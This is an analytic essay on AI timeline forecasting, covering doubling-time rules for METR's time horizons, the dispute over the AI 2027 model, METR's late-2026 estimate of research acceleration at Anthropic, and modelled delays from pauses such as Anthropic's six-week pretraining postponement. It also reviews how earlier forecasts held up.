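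Recent data can't easily distinguish between the rules. After three doublings they differ by little more than a month, as the first row shows, which is small compared with the uncertainty in measuring a time horizon. The longer record helps somewhat. Extended backwards, the shrinking rule implies that the previous ten doublings took about 75 months, close to the 70 months implied by METR's original estimate of a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. But a single change to a faster pace in 2024 would produce a similar record without giving any reason to expect doublings to keep getting shorter.

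Defenders of the shrinking rule also have an argument that doesn't rely on the record. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project without learning many new skills, whereas going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task may require several. An AI system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so a curve that reaches infinity isn't necessarily absurd. However, the argument doesn't show that the reduction is 10 percent, and a reduction of 5 percent would put the limit at 80 months.

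The arithmetic can also show that a person's beliefs are inconsistent. Someone might think that the time horizon is one hour, that it doubles every four months, that replacing programmers requires a horizon of 1,024 hours, and that AI will replace them within two years. Each belief may sound reasonable, but reaching 1,024 hours would take ten doublings, or 40 months.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 forecast

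In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main objection was that the forecast's shrinking-doubling curve had neither a strong conceptual argument nor a good fit to existing data to support it. In titotal's view, a model should have at least one of these before anyone bases decisions on it. The program had only about 300 lines of code by titotal's count, which titotal said isn't necessarily a bad thing.

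A reader of the critique also complained that the model had no error bars on some of its most important inputs. This is a serious fault in a program meant to turn uncertainty about inputs into uncertainty about dates. Every run shares whatever the modellers held fixed, so even a wide spread of simulated dates can be too narrow.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had read a draft of the critique and thanked titotal for the work. He defended the model as the "least bad" one. He argued that publishing it let readers see where the dates in *AI 2027* came from and let others criticise the model or build on it. That is a good reason to publish a model but not to believe its dates, though readers could use the code without believing them. *The practical value of flawed models* (2025) had earlier set the probability of the shrinking curve to about zero, because the curve looked suspicious, and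 run the program again. In the toy version with two coins, adding a third coin to choose between the constant and shrinking rules gives a median of about 39 months. Removing that coin and keeping the constant rule returns the median to 48 months.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* (2025) welcomed titotal's challenge but argued that titotal demanded a very close match with past data throughout, and went too far in several places. Forecasters who expect AI to change the speed of research have some reason to expect the future to depart from the old trend. But they still have to say when it will depart and by how much, and past data can't provide those numbers either.

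Lifland released a revised model that June. By titotal's count, it met some of the objections but not most of them. The project replaced it with the AI Futures Model around the end of the year. At first this model also relied on time horizons, using them to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that the method had "huge weaknesses". They wrote that it was unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation, and that disagreement about the shape of the curve could lead to vastly different predictions. This was close to titotal's main complaint.

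They added two other ways to set the requirement, from AI companies' revenue and from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They preferred the second, which extrapolates the uplift minus one. For example, if AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and full automation corresponds to nine times, uplift minus one has to grow from 0.5 to 8, which is four doublings. Forecasters can at least ask programmers about uplift, though programmers may overestimate it, and forecasters still have to choose the level of uplift that corresponds to full automation.

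### The forecasts of November 2026

METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated in November that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the model had put the probability of this much acceleration by November below 4 percent, even with the inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress.

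They responded by calculating new dates in several ways. They define the milestone, a *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
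| Extend self-reported gains in productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The last method applies Bayes' theorem by keeping the equations unchanged and discarding the runs that don't match the new evidence. But fewer than one run in 25 had reached the observed speed, so the remaining runs come from the extremes of the input ranges, where modellers usually have the least evidence. Such a surprising result is also a reason to suspect the equations. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

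Weighing everything, all the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

METR's report influenced these forecasts more than any other piece of evidence, so the methods in the table don't amount to four independent confirmations. Outsiders can't check much of the report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data because it could have helped competitors. An acceleration near the bottom of METR's range would have been much closer to the August model's forecast.

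Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a different assumption in the model, that the step from superhuman AI researchers to AI that beats top experts in nearly every field is one more research milestone. Under this assumption, any evidence of faster AI research brings both dates forward. People who expect this step to take long often think it requires data from fields outside AI research, which faster programming won't provide. METR's findings don't test that view. Tadepalli also thinks growth in computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration, in which case the 1.7 overstates AI's contribution.

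### A six-week delay and a two-day difference

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), published the next day, reported that the project's numerical model gave a median estimate of only 2 to 3 days for the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

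The small figure depends on the assumption that other research continues. In the model, researchers still have their computing power, their current AI systems and their ability to choose good experiments, so software keeps improving while the training run waits. They lose only the extra help that the new system would have given them during those six weeks. A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose current AI makes research 1.7 times as fast and the next system would make it 1.8 times as fast. (The 1.8 is invented.) The time lost is then

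42 × (1 − 1.7/1.8) ≈ 2.3 days.

This isn't the project's own calculation, but it gives about the same answer and shows which input is open to dispute. If the next system would have doubled research speed to 3.4, the formula gives 21 days. If all research had stopped for six weeks, the answer would be 42 days. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that new pretraining matters less than it used to, because they find it plausible that companies could reach a superhuman AI researcher by improving networks they have already pretrained.

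The project has estimated the effects of other restrictions too.

| Restriction | What it changes in the model | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | The arrival of one system | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new system for research | The AI help available to researchers throughout | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
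| Waiting 60–90 days | The same | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of computing power | The number and size of experiments | About a year |

The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), in which Larsen and Dean give a rough estimate of the delay to an "intelligence explosion". For *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock ran the project's model themselves. They explain that the wait has little effect because researchers keep using the best system already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their result agrees well with Lifland's 3.5 to 5 months, but because both groups used the same model, the agreement can confirm only that they ran it correctly. Validating the model would require evidence from actual companies.

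Comparisons between rows are probably more reliable than any single date, since an error that shifts all the dates may leave the order of the restrictions unchanged. Even the order could be wrong if the model overstates how much experiments limit research. The figure of 2 to 3 days also doesn't measure whether the pause was worthwhile. Amodei's announcement, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives the main purpose as improving the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, benefits that the project's dates don't include. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (2026) adds that the company is moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring, which could slow its other research beyond the six weeks.

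### How earlier forecasts have fared

Numerical forecasts can be scored one input at a time, so an error can be traced to its source, which isn't possible with only an overall guess at a date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model and Tom Davidson's 2023 model both predicted AI capabilities from growth in computing power and software efficiency. A retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026) found that both came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But they had expected software efficiency to grow by 30 percent a year, and it grew by about 200 percent a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by about 243. Cotra had taken the estimate mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition task.

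The record of *AI 2027* is mixed. *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, and Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. That figure combined very different measures, including AI's effect on the speed of research, which the project estimated at only 17 percent of the predicted level. By November, its estimate of that effect was five months ahead of the scenario.

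The forecast dates changed with the inputs. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and of the time horizon needed for automation from three years to one. If the doubling time stays constant, the shorter required horizon alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The shorter doubling time would save 15 months over ten doublings.

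Most other forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Evidence from ordinary work points the other way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that *AI 2027* and forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks that AI systems can manage in practice. The effect on forecast dates again depends on the growth rule. If the overestimate were a factor of 100, a figure invented for illustration, about 6.6 doublings would be needed on top of the ten in the earlier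 example. These would take another 27 months if each lasted four months, but only seven if doublings kept getting shorter. The same data are evidence against shortening doublings, since OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

The forecasts for 2027 will be harder to score than a prediction about spending. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher has arrived when a company would rather give up its human researchers than its AI, but no company has to make that choice. Forecasters will have to judge whether one has arrived from signs such as research speed. In November, they depended on evidence that Anthropic had redacted.
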